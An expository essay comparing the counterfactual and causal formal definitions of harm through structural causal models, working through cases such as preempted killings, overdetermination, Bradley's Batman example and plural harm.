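# Test cases on which formal definitions of harm disagree

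## The two definitions and how a case is put to them

Harm is a basic notion in ethics and law. The Hippocratic oath forbids doctors to do it, John Stuart Mill made preventing it the test of when society may restrict someone's liberty, and a court that finds a defendant negligent must find that someone suffered it. But philosophers have had trouble defining it. Most start from the *counterfactual comparative account*, on which an event harms a person if and only if that person would have been better off without it. The account is simple and handles everyday cases well, but it seems to give the wrong answer in some well-known ones. If a gunman kills someone whom another gunman would have killed a moment later, the account implies that the shot did no harm, because the victim would have been no better off without it. If a man considers giving his friend a set of golf clubs but keeps them, the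 account implies that keeping them was a harm, because the friend would have been better off with the clubs. In 2012, the philosopher Ben Bradley took these problems to be very serious and concluded that harm is "a Frankensteinian jumble" that philosophers should replace with better-behaved notions.

Ten years later, two groups of researchers tried to save the notion of harm by defining it mathematically. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) kept the comparative account and made it precise. Under its counterfactual definition, harm is the well-being someone loses compared with what a chosen *default action* would have brought. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) built on a theory of causation instead. Under its causal definition, an act harms someone if it causes an outcome below a threshold level of well-being, the *default utility*, rather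 than causing something better. Both groups had automated systems in mind (drug dosing in one paper, self-driving cars in the other), since machines have no informal sense of harm, but the definitions apply to any agent.

Both groups state their definitions in terms of causal models. This lets anyone who has turned a story into equations calculate the verdict, and people who disagree with the verdict can look for the step that produced it. The two definitions give the same verdict on many stories, but where they differ, each group has argued that the other's verdict is wrong.

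### A poisoner and a victim

A structural causal model is a set of variables together with equations that fix how each variable depends on the others. Take about the smallest story that has a harm in it. A poisoner may or may not put poison in someone's tea. Let $A=1$ if he does and $A=0$ if he doesn't. Let $Y=1$ if the victim is alive the next morning and $Y=0$ if the victim is dead. Some people are immune to this poison, so the model needs one more variable: $E=1$ if the poison would kill this particular victim, and $E=0$ if it wouldn't. The equation for the victim's fate is

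$$y = 1 - a \cdot e$$

which is to say that the victim dies only if there is poison in the tea and the victim is vulnerable to it.

The variable $E$ is *exogenous*, which means that nothing inside the model explains it. It represents a background fact, and modellers supply its value or probability. Variables that have equations are *endogenous*. (Strictly speaking, $A$ has an equation too, with some background cause behind the poisoner's choice, but that cause plays no part in what follows.) The equations may not be circular, so the values of the background facts determine the values of all the other variables.

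The operation of *setting* a variable makes the model causal. To set $A$ to 0, one replaces the equation for $A$ with $A=0$ and leaves every other equation unchanged. Richens and colleagues write the value that $Y$ then takes as $Y_{A=0}$, or $Y_0$ for short. Beckers and colleagues write $[A \leftarrow 0]$ in front of a statement to mean that it holds after $A$ is set to 0.

Suppose that the poisoner gave the poison and the victim died, so $A=1$ and $Y=0$. An immune victim would have survived, so $E=1$. To find out whether the victim would have lived without the poison, we set $A$ to 0 and keep $E=1$, since the victim's constitution doesn't depend on what the poisoner does. The equation gives $y = 1 - 0 \cdot 1 = 1$, so the victim would have lived.

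A counterfactual differs from a statistic because it carries background facts over from the actual world into the imagined one. No trial can measure the counterfactual outcome directly, because nobody both drinks the poisoned tea and doesn't. Even two models that give the same death rates can differ on which of the dead would otherwise have lived, so both definitions need the equations.

### Harm as a loss compared with a default action

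The comparative account has us imagine that the act hadn't happened, but doesn't specify what would have happened instead, and how badly off the victim looks by comparison may depend on that. Richens and colleagues therefore require whoever is asking about harm to name a default action, written $\bar a$. The natural default is a placebo when the question is how much harm a drug does, and the standard clinical policy when it is how much harm a negligent medical decision did.

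Their Definition 3 then takes the harm done by an action $a$, in circumstances $x$ and with outcome $y$, to be

$$h = \int p(y^*)\,\ell(y^*)\,dy^*, \qquad \text{where } \ell(y^*) = \max\{U(\bar a,x,y^*) - U(a,x,y),\; 0\}$$

In this formula, $U(a,x,y)$ is the utility of what actually happened, a number for how good it was by the affected person's own standards. $U(\bar a,x,y^*)$ is the utility of an imagined outcome $y^*$ under the default action. The $\max$ sets the loss $\ell(y^*)$ to zero when the imagined outcome is no better than the actual one, so that gains relative to some imagined outcomes can't offset losses relative to others. The weight $p(y^*)$ is the probability that $Y_{\bar a}=y^*$, meaning that the default action would have led to $y^*$, given the observed act, outcome, and circumstances $x$, which are facts that the act can't influence. The integral averages the loss over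 the imagined outcomes, and is just a sum when there are finitely many. The whole calculation uses one causal model, which Richens and colleagues call $\mathcal{M}$.

For the poisoner, let life have utility 1 and death utility 0, and let the default action be to leave the tea alone, $\bar a = 0$. Given the death, it is certain that $E=1$ and therefore that $Y_0=1$. The harm is then $1 \cdot \max\{0, 1-0\} = 1$. If the victim had been immune, the formula would have given 0.

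The formula can also be used to calculate expected harm before the outcome is known. If nine people in ten are vulnerable, the expected harm of poisoning someone's tea is $0.9 \cdot 1 + 0.1 \cdot 0 = 0.9$. Richens and colleagues define benefit in the same way with the subtraction reversed, and they prove that expected benefit minus expected harm equals the difference in expected utility between the act and the default action. Here the expected benefit is 0 and the expected harm is 0.9, and poisoning the tea lowers the victim's expected utility by 0.9, from 1 to 0.1.

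Definition 3 lets every consequence of the act change along with the act, and Richens and colleagues call the result the *total harm*. Sometimes they want to leave part of it out. Their Definition 9 gives a *path-specific harm*, for which the questioner chooses which causal routes from the act to the outcome count. If one draws the model as a graph, with an arrow from each variable to whatever depends on it directly, the questioner picks a set $g$ of arrows to keep open and closes the rest. The imagined outcome then comes from a modified model $\mathcal{M}_g$. Wherever an arrow is closed, the variable at its head goes on receiving the value that the variable at its tail *actually* had, as though the default action had made no difference there. Otherwise the formula is the same. If $p_g(y^*)$ is the chance that the default action leads to $y^*$ in the modified model, again given everything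 that someone has observed, then the path-specific harm is

$$h_g = \int p_g(y^*)\,\ell(y^*)\,dy^*$$

A more complicated version of the poisoning story shows the effect of this. The poison only makes the victim ill, the illness brings a nurse, and the nurse also treats an old complaint that the victim had been neglecting. The victim's condition, scored out of ten, is 6 with neither poison nor nurse, 8 with the nurse alone, 3 with both, and 1 with the poison alone. The nurse comes if and only if the victim is poisoned. The victim is in fact poisoned, so the actual score is 3.

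With every arrow open, the nurse doesn't come unless there is poison, and the total harm is $6-3=3$. If the arrow from the poisoning to the nurse is closed, she comes even without the poison. The victim would then have scored 8, so the *direct harm* is $8-3=5$. If only the route through the nurse is open, the victim still gets the poison but no nurse comes, and the victim would have scored 1. Along that route the poisoning did no harm and brought a benefit of $3-1=2$.

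Richens and colleagues think a question about harm is incomplete until the questioner specifies a causal model, a utility function, a default action (or a default policy or event) and, if wanted, a set of paths. They therefore don't think any one of these figures is *the* harm. They compare harm to a treatment effect in medical statistics. We can't say whether a drug is effective until we specify what it is compared with, and we don't expect the definition of a treatment effect to specify the control group.

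### Harm as the cause of a bad outcome

Beckers and colleagues start from the observation that people speak of *causing* harm, so that a definition of harm had better come with a definition of cause. The obvious candidate is the *but-for cause*, an event without which the outcome would not have happened. The poison in the tea is a but-for cause of the death. But philosophers of causation gave up on this as the whole story long ago, because of the same tales of backup killers that embarrass the comparative account. Beckers and colleagues therefore use a definition of *actual cause* that Halpern published in 2015, which allows an investigator to hold some facts fixed before running the but-for test. They put it in contrastive form. An event $X=x$, rather than $X=x'$, is an actual cause of $\varphi$ rather than $\varphi'$ if three conditions hold:

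- **AC1.** $X=x$ and $\varphi$ both actually happened.
- **AC2.** There is some set $W$ of variables, with actual values $w$, such that if $X$ had been $x'$ while $W$ stayed at $w$, then $\varphi'$ would have happened, where $\varphi'$ is incompatible with $\varphi$.
- **AC3.** $X$ is minimal, in that no smaller part of it meets these conditions by itself.

Most of the work happens in AC2. The variables in $W$, held at their actual values, form the *contingency*. The contingency may be empty, and then AC2 is simply the but-for test. What an investigator may not do is hold a variable at a value that it didn't have, so there is no inventing of convenient circumstances. AC3 keeps out passengers: if the poisoner was wearing a hat, then "he poisoned the tea and wore a hat" is not a cause of the death, because the poisoning suffices without the hat. (The wording of AC3 changes a little from one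 version of the paper to the next. Nothing hangs on this when a single variable stands for the act.)

To get from causes to harm, the model needs an outcome variable $O$, which bundles together everything that matters for the person's well-being, a utility function $\mathbf{u}$ that gives each outcome a number, and the default utility $d$. Then $X=x$ harms the person if there is some alternative $x'$ for which H1 and H2 hold, and *strictly* harms them if H3 holds for that alternative as well:

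- **H1.** The actual outcome $o$ is below the default utility: $\mathbf{u}(o) < d$.
- **H2.** $X=x$ rather than $X=x'$ is an actual cause of $o$ rather than of some better outcome $o'$, with $\mathbf{u}(o) < \mathbf{u}(o')$.
- **H3.** $\mathbf{u}(o) \le \mathbf{u}(o'')$, where $o''$ is what would have followed from $x'$ with nothing held fixed.

H2 is close to a definition the philosopher Bontly proposed in 2016, under which an event harms a person if it, rather than some contrasting event, causes a state worse for that person than a contrasting state. Beckers and colleagues supply the missing definition of "causes", replace states with outcomes that have utilities, and add the threshold in H1.

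The definition needs the contrast as well as the threshold because the default may be out of reach. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2024), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, the longer journal version of their paper, give the example of a disease for which surgery can bring only temporary relief. A successful operation causes the patient's resulting state, which is below the default of being alive and healthy. If harm were just causing an outcome below the default, the operation would count as a harm, which would be odd when nothing better was possible. H2 prevents this because it requires that some alternative would have brought about a better outcome.

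H3 is meant for acts that prevent something worse by causing something bad. It seldom matters, because harm and strict harm can differ only if the outcome has at least three levels and the contingency changes what the alternative act would have led to.

The lone poisoner case meets every condition if the default utility is that of being alive, $d=1$. The poisoning and the death both happened (AC1). If $A$ is set to 0 with an empty contingency, the victim lives (AC2). The act is a single variable, so there is nothing to prune (AC3). Death has utility 0, which is below the default of 1 (H1). The poisoning caused death rather than survival, and survival has higher utility (H2). If $A$ is set to 0 with nothing held fixed, the victim still survives, and survival is no worse than death (H3). The poisoner therefore strictly harmed the victim. The counterfactual definition also counts this as harm,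 with a value of 1.

This agreement depends on sensible defaults. If the default action is the poisoning itself, the counterfactual definition gives a harm of zero, because no act is worse than itself. If the default utility is 0, the causal definition also finds no harm, because the utility of death isn't below 0. Nobody would choose either default here, but in less obvious stories the choice of default can decide the verdict by itself. Applying both definitions to a story therefore requires one shared set of variables, equations, background facts and utilities, plus a default action (and perhaps some closed paths) for the counterfactual definition and a default utility for the causal one.

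### Where the machinery differs

A default action is a baseline for what people do, and a default utility is a baseline for how they fare. In a given background state, one can set the default utility to the utility of whatever the default action would have led to, but it may also be a utility that no available act would have achieved. Each kind of default excludes some cases from counting as harm. Under the counterfactual definition, performing the default action can never count as a harm. Under the causal definition, nothing can count as a harm if the person ends up at or above the default utility, however they got there. Much of the argument between the two groups is about whether these exclusions are acceptable.

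The definitions also treat alternatives differently. Suppose that the poisoner can give no poison (the victim is fine, utility 1), a half dose (the victim is ill, utility 0.5) or a full dose (the victim dies, utility 0), and that he gives the half dose. Under the counterfactual definition, the questioner must choose a default act. If the default is no poison, the harm is 0.5. If it is a full dose, there is no harm, and the victim gains. The causal definition doesn't require this choice. With a default utility of 1, H1 and H2 hold if at least *one* alternative satisfies them, and giving no poison does, whether or not a full dose was also possible. The verdict can therefore depend on which alternatives the modeller lists as values of the act's variable. If a better option is added, an act that looked harmless may become a harm, provided that the outcome is below the default utility.

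There is a parallel difference in how the definitions treat what lies between the act and the outcome. In the nurse case, closing the arrow from the poisoning to the nurse has the same effect as holding the nurse's presence fixed in a contingency, and both give the imagined score of 8. An analyst can reproduce any contingency by closing every arrow that leads into the variables it holds fixed, because a variable that receives only actual values keeps its own actual value. Paths can also separate effects that contingencies cannot. Finding what the poisoning did through the nurse alone required the victim to receive the poison while the nurse behaved as if there were none, and no contingency can produce that combination once $A$ is set to 0.

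Who does the choosing matters more for the verdicts. Under the causal definition, a single contingency that works, anywhere in the model, is enough. Under the counterfactual definition, the questioner selects the paths, and a different selection may change the answer. In one of their examples, Richens and colleagues liken the causal definition to computing the path-specific harm for every possible set of paths and keeping the largest. Beckers and colleagues answer that a free choice of paths lets the modeller tailor the result.

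A smaller difference is that the counterfactual definition returns an amount, while the causal definition in its basic form returns a yes or a no. *Quantifying Harm*, a companion paper by Beckers and colleagues, adds degrees to the causal definition. Beckers and colleagues also assume finitely many variables, each with finitely many values, and checking for harm requires a search through alternatives and contingencies. They acknowledge that this search is intractable in general, but they expect most practical models to be small. Richens and colleagues can handle continuous quantities such as drug doses, but only if the equations are known, which is a demanding condition.

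### Whether one definition contains the other

In Appendix E of the long version of their paper, Richens and colleagues claim that for stories with one action and one outcome, the causal definition reduces to their own with some extra conditions. They consider one background state at a time, so that nothing is left to chance, and let utility depend only on the outcome, not on the act. There is then harm in the causal sense exactly when the actual utility is below $d$ and the largest counterfactual harm, taken over all possible default actions, is above zero.

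For such stories the claim is correct, and it takes only a few lines to see why. When the model contains just an act and an outcome, there is nothing useful to hold fixed. Holding the outcome at its actual value would only prevent it from changing, and facts that the act can't influence stay where they are anyway. So AC2 shrinks to the but-for test, and H2 says merely that some alternative $a'$ would have led to something better. In symbols,

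$$\max_{a'} \; \max\{0,\; U(Y_{a'}) - U(y)\} > 0$$

which is the counterfactual harm maximised over default actions. H1 then adds the threshold. In the half-dose story the largest figure is 0.5, from the default of no poison, and the victim's actual utility of 0.5 is below the threshold of 1. The recipe gives harm, as it should.

Beckers and colleagues had already made much the same observation in their own notation. They translate the comparative account as saying that an act harms someone if the outcome would have been better under some alternative act. Without its probabilities and amounts, they point out, the counterfactual definition is the same as this translation, except that the default action replaces "some alternative act".

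Richens and colleagues also claim that the equivalence holds in more complicated models if we consider only strict harm. Their reason is that H3 implies H2 and does not involve contingencies. This seems to be a slip. H3 requires only that the alternative would have led to an outcome that is *no worse*, so it also holds when the outcome would have been the same, and in that case it does not imply H2. When a killer has a backup, for example, the victim dies either way, so H3 holds by equality, while H2 can still hold under a contingency. The result is strict harm under the causal definition and a total harm of zero under the counterfactual one. Beckers and colleagues stated the condition correctly in 2024. For an outcome below the default utility and a given alternative, strict harm and the comparative account can disagree only when the alternative would have led to the same utility.

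If a story needs only an act and an outcome, the two definitions can disagree only about the defaults or the list of alternatives. They can disagree about causation itself only if the story also includes an event between the act and the outcome.

### The order of the exchange

The papers respond to one another, and some arguments appear only in certain versions, so their order matters. The exchange began with a talk by Richens. *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, which proposes the causal definition, says in a footnote that one of its authors attended the talk and that it prompted them to look carefully at harm. The short version of that paper and Richens, Beard and Thompson's *Counterfactual harm* both appeared in the 2022 proceedings of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. The short version already contains conditions AC1 to AC3 and H1 to H3, and it raises two objections to the counterfactual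 definition. The first is that the definition can never count a default action as harmful. The second is that it relies on but-for causation and tries to fix the resulting problems with an unexplained choice of paths. The companion paper, *Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022), applies these objections to amounts of harm.

Richens and colleagues replied in Appendix E of their long version, which also contains the reduction claim. They object that the causal definition counts harmless acts as harmful, mishandles omissions, lets one person's kindness cancel another's wrong, always compares an act with the best one available to the agent, and is impossible to compute in realistic models. Several of the test cases come from this appendix, including a drowning soldier whose officer stands by, a robbery that a gift of golf clubs would have prevented, and a theft that a colleague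 compensates for.

Beckers and colleagues responded to part of this in the 2024 journal version. They stand by their verdicts on the robbery and the repaid theft. They regard harm as morally neutral and say that Richens and colleagues confuse it with blame. They are less firm about the drowning soldier, where they describe a simpler story with the same difficulty, concede that the verdict about causation in it sounds implausible, and leave the matter as an unsolved problem for theories of causation in general. They also quietly fixed one of their own arguments. In 2022 they had objected that doing what is "morally preferable" can cause harm by accident, and Richens and colleagues had answered that a default action is only a baseline and needn't be morally preferable. In the 2024 text, the objection is about a "perfectly reasonable default action" instead.

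The most recent text is a 2026 revision of *Quantifying Harm*, still under review, with a note that Halpern died in February of that year. In it, Beckers and colleagues defend comparing an act with all of its alternatives at once, a practice attacked in Appendix E. They drop H3 from the discussion because, they say, it rarely plays a role, and they apply their criticisms of the counterfactual definition to a newer dispute among statisticians over what counts as harm in precision medicine.

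## Preempted killings and two assassins who fire at once

In a case of preemption, one event brings about an outcome and thereby stops a second event from bringing it about. The philosopher David Lewis used such cases to argue that an event can cause something that would have happened anyway, and Beckers and colleagues consider this conclusion universally accepted now. The same cases are also a problem for the comparative account of harm.

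### A killer with a backup

Suppose that a gunman shoots someone dead while a second gunman watches from across the street, with orders to fire if the first one doesn't. Let $A=1$ if the first gunman fires, $B=1$ if the backup fires, and $Y=1$ if the victim lives. The equations are

$$b = 1 - a, \qquad y = (1-a)(1-b)$$

The backup fires only if the first gunman doesn't, and the victim lives only if nobody fires. In fact $a=1$, $b=0$ and $y=0$. Let life have utility 1 and death utility 0, let the default action be to hold fire, and let the default utility be that of being alive. (The calculations for this story come from neither group's papers, though both groups discuss cases of the same shape.)

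To get the total harm, we set $A$ to 0. The backup then fires, so $b=1$ and $y=(1-0)(1-1)=0$. The victim is dead in both the imagined world and the actual one, so the loss is $\max\{0-0,\,0\}=0$, and by this measure the killer did no harm.

With the arrow from $A$ to $B$ closed, the backup still behaves as though the first gunman had fired, so $b$ stays at 0 and $y=(1-0)(1-0)=1$. The direct harm is therefore 1.

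The killer keeps the backup from firing, but the formula for benefit assigns this a value of 0. If only the route through the backup is open, the victim still receives the first bullet and the backup fires as well, so the victim is dead either way. The direct harm is 1 and the total harm is 0, with no indirect benefit to account for the difference. In the story of the poisoned patient and the nurse, the parts did add up to the whole ($5-2=3$), but they don't always.

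The causal definition allows $B$ to be held at 0, because the backup did not fire. If $A$ is then set to 0, nobody fires and the victim lives. The shot is therefore an actual cause of death rather than survival, and death has less than the default utility, so H1 and H2 hold. H3 holds with equality, so the shot was a strict harm under this definition, which does not require selecting a path.

Still, the combination that the result depends on, in which neither gunman fires, could not have occurred given the backup's orders. AC2 allows it anyway, because every variable in the contingency keeps its actual value. Few people will object to this when the act is a shooting, but it looks much harder to accept in the case of the drowning soldier.

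Both ways of getting a harm of 1 require a variable for the backup. If a modeller leaves it out and substitutes its equation into the equation for $Y$, the result is $y = (1-a)\,a$, which is 0 whether $a$ is 0 or 1. This equation fits the story, but the model no longer has an arrow to close or a fact to hold fixed, so under both definitions the killer did no harm.

### Robbed golf clubs and a bombed camp

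Richens and colleagues use a gentler version of the story. Alice robs Bob of his golf clubs, and if she hadn't, Eve would have robbed him a moment later. With $A=1$ if Alice robs Bob, $E=1$ if Eve does, and $B=1$ if Bob still has his clubs, they write

$$e = 1-a, \qquad b = 1-(a \vee e)$$

where $\vee$ means "or". Bob's utility is 1 with the clubs and 0 without them. These are the backup gunman's equations with clubs in place of a life, so the total harm is 0. To get a harm of 1, they close the arrow from Alice to Eve.

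Richens and colleagues also give a reason for closing the path through Eve. Alice's robbery is an actual cause of Bob's losing his clubs, but it is also an actual cause of Eve's not robbing him, and Eve's robbery would have been just as bad. Richens and colleagues think that people who call Alice's action harmful mean its direct effect on Bob, apart from its effect on Eve's plans. They sketch a second model that separates each thief's decision from the robbery itself and records who got there first. In that model, the arrow to close runs from Alice's robbery to Eve's, and the answer is the same.

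The causal definition also counts Alice's robbery as a harm, with $E$ held at 0 and the default utility set to that of having the clubs. The two groups therefore agree that Alice caused harm, but disagree about whether someone should have to choose a path to reach that conclusion.

In an example from Beckers and colleagues, a military drone has to decide whether to bomb a camp that may belong to rebels. Two camps are close together, one of refugees and one of rebels who are about to attack the refugees and kill them all. The drone bombs the camp, which turns out to be the refugees'. Beckers and colleagues report the intuition that the drone harmed the refugees, even though they would have died anyway.

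If the rebels never attack a camp that no longer exists, then the backup gunman's equations fit this story, with the attack in the place of the backup's shot. But the drone had an option that the gunman lacked, which was to bomb the other camp, and this would presumably have stopped the attack. Suppose the modeller lists that option as a value of the act's variable. Then the refugees would have lived under one of the alternatives with nothing held fixed, and the bombing is a but-for cause of their deaths. The causal definition gives harm without a contingency. The total harm under the counterfactual definition is now 1 if the default action is to bomb the rebels, and still 0 if the default is to do nothing. (This extension is not in the paper.)

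### A heart attack and a cannonball

In Bradley's case, Batman drops dead of a heart attack, and a millisecond later a flaming cannonball hits his body. The cannonball would have killed him if he had still been alive. Bradley thinks the heart attack was obviously harmful and that the cannonball seems irrelevant.

In the case of the killer with a backup, the backup never fired, so an investigator could hold that fact fixed. Here the cannonball did arrive, and a contingency may not include the false statement that it missed.

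Consider first the smallest model anyone might write down. Let $H=1$ if Batman has a heart attack, $C=1$ if the cannonball hits him, and $D=1$ if he dies, with

$$d = h \vee c$$

and $h=c=1$. Without the heart attack the cannonball kills him, so the total harm of the heart attack is 0. Closing arrows doesn't help. Only one arrow leaves $H$, and it runs straight to $D$. If it is open, Batman dies of the cannonball, and if it is closed, $D$ goes on receiving the value $h=1$ and he dies of the heart attack. The causal definition does no better, since the only other fact to hold is $c=1$, and that kills him too. In this model the heart attack alone did not harm Batman under either definition. Nor did the cannonball, because $H$ and $C$ play exactly the same part in the equation, and nothing in it records which of them got to him first.

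Beckers and colleagues therefore add two variables: $S=1$ if Batman died of the heart attack and $K=1$ if the cannonball killed him. Their equations amount to

$$s = h, \qquad k = (1-s)\,c, \qquad d = s \vee k$$

The middle equation represents the order of events by letting the cannonball kill Batman only if it hits him while his heart is still beating. The actual values are $s=1$, $k=0$ and $d=1$. Because the cannonball did not kill Batman, we may hold $K$ at 0, and with $K$ at 0 and no heart attack, he lives. If the default utility is that of being alive, the heart attack harmed him.

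The counterfactual definition can give the same verdict. The total harm is still 0, because without the heart attack $k$ becomes 1, but if the arrow from $S$ to $K$ is closed, $k$ stays at 0 and the harm is 1. This arrow corresponds to the one from Alice's robbery to Eve's, and Beckers and colleagues grant that a suitable choice of paths gives their own verdict in both cases. The richer model also correctly implies that the cannonball does no harm. Without the cannonball, $s=1$ and Batman is still dead, whichever facts are held fixed.

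Halpern had made the same repair in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015), where he introduced his definition of actual cause. He used a well-known story in which two children, Suzy and Billy, both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's rock arrives first. The naive model does not distinguish between the children, and doing so requires two more variables.

A modeller who includes a variable for "died of the heart attack" has arguably already decided what killed Batman. Beckers and colleagues say that a causal model doesn't determine a unique verdict by itself. They consider it useful because it makes modellers commit themselves on points that an informal story leaves open, so that others can dispute those choices. In this case, a coroner could at least check the cause of death.

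They mention that putting times on the variables is another way to bring in the order of events. In about the simplest version (the calculation is not theirs), Batman's outcome has utility 1 if he lives on, 0 if he dies of the heart attack, and some tiny $\varepsilon$ if he lives for the extra millisecond and then dies of the cannonball. Without the heart attack he would have got $\varepsilon$, so the heart attack harmed him under both definitions, with no need for a contingency or a closed arrow. But the counterfactual harm is only $\varepsilon$, the value of one millisecond of life, and presumably that isn't what Bradley had in mind when he called the heart attack harmful. To count the loss of the rest of Batman's life as harm from the heart attack, one still has to imagine a world in which the cannonball doesn't kill him.

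### Two assassins

Suppose now that two assassins who know nothing of each other fire at the same instant. Either bullet would kill, and both strike together. This is overdetermination rather than preemption, since neither shot stops the other from taking effect. The equation for the victim is the same as before, $y=(1-a)(1-b)$, but $b$ no longer depends on $a$, and in fact $a=b=1$. (Again, the calculations come from neither group's papers.)

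If the first assassin had taken the default action of holding fire, the second assassin's bullet would still have killed the victim, so $y=0$ and the total harm is 0. The same is true of the second assassin, so neither counts as having harmed the victim, even though he was murdered.

Closing paths rescued the verdict in every case so far, but here it can't. The first assassin's shot made no difference to the second assassin's, so there is no arrow between them to close. More detail doesn't help either. A modeller could add a variable for each bullet's reaching the heart, as Beckers and colleagues did for Batman, but both of these would have the value 1, with no arrow between them. Batman's cannonball failed to kill him, and that failure was the fact to hold on to. Neither of the two bullets failed at anything. (If two bullets kill more quickly or more painfully than one, then each shot did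 make things a little worse. The story stipulates that they don't.)

The causal definition has the same problem when each shot is considered alone. AC2 fails because the only fact worth holding fixed is that the other assassin fired, which guarantees the death. But a candidate cause may be a conjunction, so the two shots can be tested together. If neither assassin fires, the victim lives, so the pair satisfies AC2 with nothing held fixed. It also satisfies AC3, because neither shot would pass the test alone. "Both fired", rather than "neither fired", is therefore an actual cause of death rather than survival. H1, H2 and H3 all hold, so the pair of shots strictly harmed the victim.

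Other work on causation reaches the same result for a forest that burns down after a lightning strike and an arsonist's match, when either would have been enough. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (2026) applies Halpern's definition step by step and finds that neither event is a cause on its own, but the two together are. Halpern calls the lightning and the match each *part of a cause* rather than a cause, because the outcome changes only if both do. Beckers and colleagues adopt the phrase, counting an event as part of a cause if it is one of two or more conjuncts that together make up an actual cause.

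In their definition of harm, however, H2 requires a cause, and part of a cause is not enough. One could amend the definition so that an act harms someone if it is part of a conjunction that harms them. Each assassin would then have harmed the victim. But the amendment would make it even more important to get the model right. In the small model of Batman's death, the cannonball is also part of a cause, so it would count as having harmed a man who was already dead.

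The unamended verdict is uncomfortable when compared with the case of two poisoners who each put half a lethal dose in someone's tea. Both half-doses are needed to kill, so $y = 1 - ab$. If either poisoner had abstained, the victim would have lived, so each is a but-for cause of the death, and each did a harm of 1 under the counterfactual definition and a strict harm under the causal one. A poisoner who adds half a lethal dose therefore harms the victim, while one who adds a full dose does not if someone else adds a full dose too.

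Halpern thinks his definition's ability to tell these two structures apart is arguably a good feature. *What caused what?* (2017) proposes a rival account of actual causes based on information theory. It agrees that a definition ought to distinguish the two structures, but suggests that Halpern's has them the wrong way round. On the rival account, the joint event is the cause when it takes both events to start the fire. When either event would have been enough, one of them is the cause, but it is indeterminate which. I think this is closer to how most people would describe the two cases, at least for the fire, though an indeterminate cause would leave a court with the problem of which assassin to blame.

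Halpern also has a measure of responsibility, which *Tracing Actual Causes* applies to the fire. It is one divided by the total number of variables in the cause and the contingency. Each assassin gets $1/(2+0)=1/2$, the killer with a backup gets $1/(1+1)=1/2$, and the lone poisoner gets 1. By this measure, the killer with a backup is as responsible as each assassin, although under the causal definition he harmed his victim and neither assassin did so individually.

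An older definition of causation gives a different answer. Halpern and Pearl's *Causes and Explanations* (2013) lets an investigator set other variables to values they did not have, provided that the outcome still occurs when the candidate cause stays in place. Their example has two arsonists, either of whose matches would burn down the forest. If the second match had not been lit, the forest would have burned with the first match but not without it, so the first match is a cause. By the same reasoning, so is the second. *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013) traces this result to the clause that permits such contingencies. If H2 uses the older definition, each assassin harmed the victim, because the victim would have lived if that assassin had held fire and the other had too.

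Beckers and colleagues remark that most of what they say would carry over to other definitions of actual causation. Their verdict on the assassins would not. But the older definition has problems too. A longer version of *Causes and Explanations* acknowledges that a single match is a cause both when one match is enough and when it takes two, and leaves it to a theory of explanation to distinguish the scenarios. In the small model of Batman's death, the older definition cannot count the heart attack as a harm without also counting the cannonball as one.

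### Harm that several events do together

Some philosophers would attribute the harm to the pair of shots. Derek Parfit suggested, and Neil Feit later defended, a principle of *plural harm*. According to this principle, as stated in *Over-determined Harms and Harmless Pluralities*, several events together harm someone if and only if they are the smallest plurality of events such that, if none of them had occurred, the person would have been better off. The two shots satisfy this condition. Like AC3, the word "smallest" excludes irrelevant events, such as a bystander's wave.

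The counterfactual definition can give a similar result if the questioner treats the two shots as one event and takes "neither fires" as the default. The victim would then have lived, so the harm is 1. But Definition 3 doesn't require the event to be minimal, so the two shots plus the bystander's wave would also have a harm of 1.

On the plural harm view, the heart attack and the cannonball harmed Batman together, but neither did so alone. The causal definition gives the same result in the small model, before anyone adds variables for what killed him. Whether one can accept this result without adding those variables depends on how firmly one believes that the heart attack by itself harmed him.

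*Over-determined Harms and Harmless Pluralities* argues that the principle rests on a natural mistake about which comparison to make. If just one assassin had held fire, the pair of shots would not have occurred, but the victim would still have died. He would have survived only if neither had fired. The causal definition doesn't answer this objection, but it makes the choice of comparison explicit by requiring a stated contrast. The pair of shots is a cause of death relative to "neither fired", but not relative to "only the second fired".

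Plural harm has more difficulty with preemption, because the second killing never happens and so can't belong to a plurality of actual events. Feit responds by looking for actual events that would have led to the second killing. In the case of the killer with a backup, the order to the backup might be such an event. The victim would have lived if both the shot and the order had been absent, but not if only one had. Preemption is harder to handle when the same person is responsible for both the actual harm and the one it preempts, as in Alastair Norcross's story of a coach who chokes a philosopher he would otherwise have dismembered. Jedenheim Edling argues that Feit's account fails on Norcross's cases and proposes a new principle of plural harm to deal with them.

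In *The Worse Than Nothing Account of Harm and the Preemption Problem*, Immerman holds that one harms people only by leaving them worse off than if one had done nothing, and accepts that a preempting killer may do no harm. A story in the paper shows how much the harm done by a group can differ from the harm done by its members. Two gangsters murder a witness. One knocks him unconscious with a toxin, and the other stabs him. Without the toxin, the witness would have been awake for the stabbing, and without the stabbing, he would have woken in agony and died hours later. If neither gangster had acted, he would have lived.

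Illustrative utilities for these outcomes, not taken from Immerman, are 0.2 for the death he actually had, 0.1 for being stabbed awake, 0 for the slow death and 1 for survival. Each act has a total harm of 0 and brings a benefit, which is 0.1 for the toxin and 0.2 for the stabbing. Under the causal definition, neither act harms the witness, because no alternative to either one alone leads to a better outcome. The two acts together strictly harm him, since he survives only if neither occurs. Immerman likewise concludes that the set of acts was harmful, but leaves open whether each act in a harmful set is itself a harm and how to divide the harm among them.

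### Who chooses the paths

In the preemption cases, the counterfactual definition gives the intuitive verdict only when somebody closes the right arrow. Beckers and colleagues object to this freedom to tailor results, and say that a definition that uses paths needs a principled account of how to choose them. In the journal version, they add that Richens and colleagues set out to answer whether an agent's action caused harm, and have not done so if the answer depends on free choices of both the default and the paths.

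The reply is that the path is part of the question, just as the control group is part of a question about a treatment effect, so researchers must specify which path they mean. Richens and colleagues add that the causal definition also requires someone to choose a default utility.

They illustrate the point with a badly designed drug trial in which the patients who get no treatment receive extra care instead. Suppose for simplicity that the extra care works exactly as well as the drug, so that a patient recovers with either. (The equations are not in the paper.) With $T$ for treatment, $C$ for extra care and $R$ for recovery,

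$$c = 1-t, \qquad r = t \vee c$$

For a treated patient, the total benefit of the drug is 0, because without it the patient would have received the care and recovered. If the arrow from treatment to care is closed, the benefit is 1. The equations are the same as in the backup gunman case, with recovery in place of death. Nobody would call it tailoring if a statistician closed that arrow to measure the effect of the drug itself. A hospital could also properly leave the arrow open to find out whether its patients were better off in the treated group.

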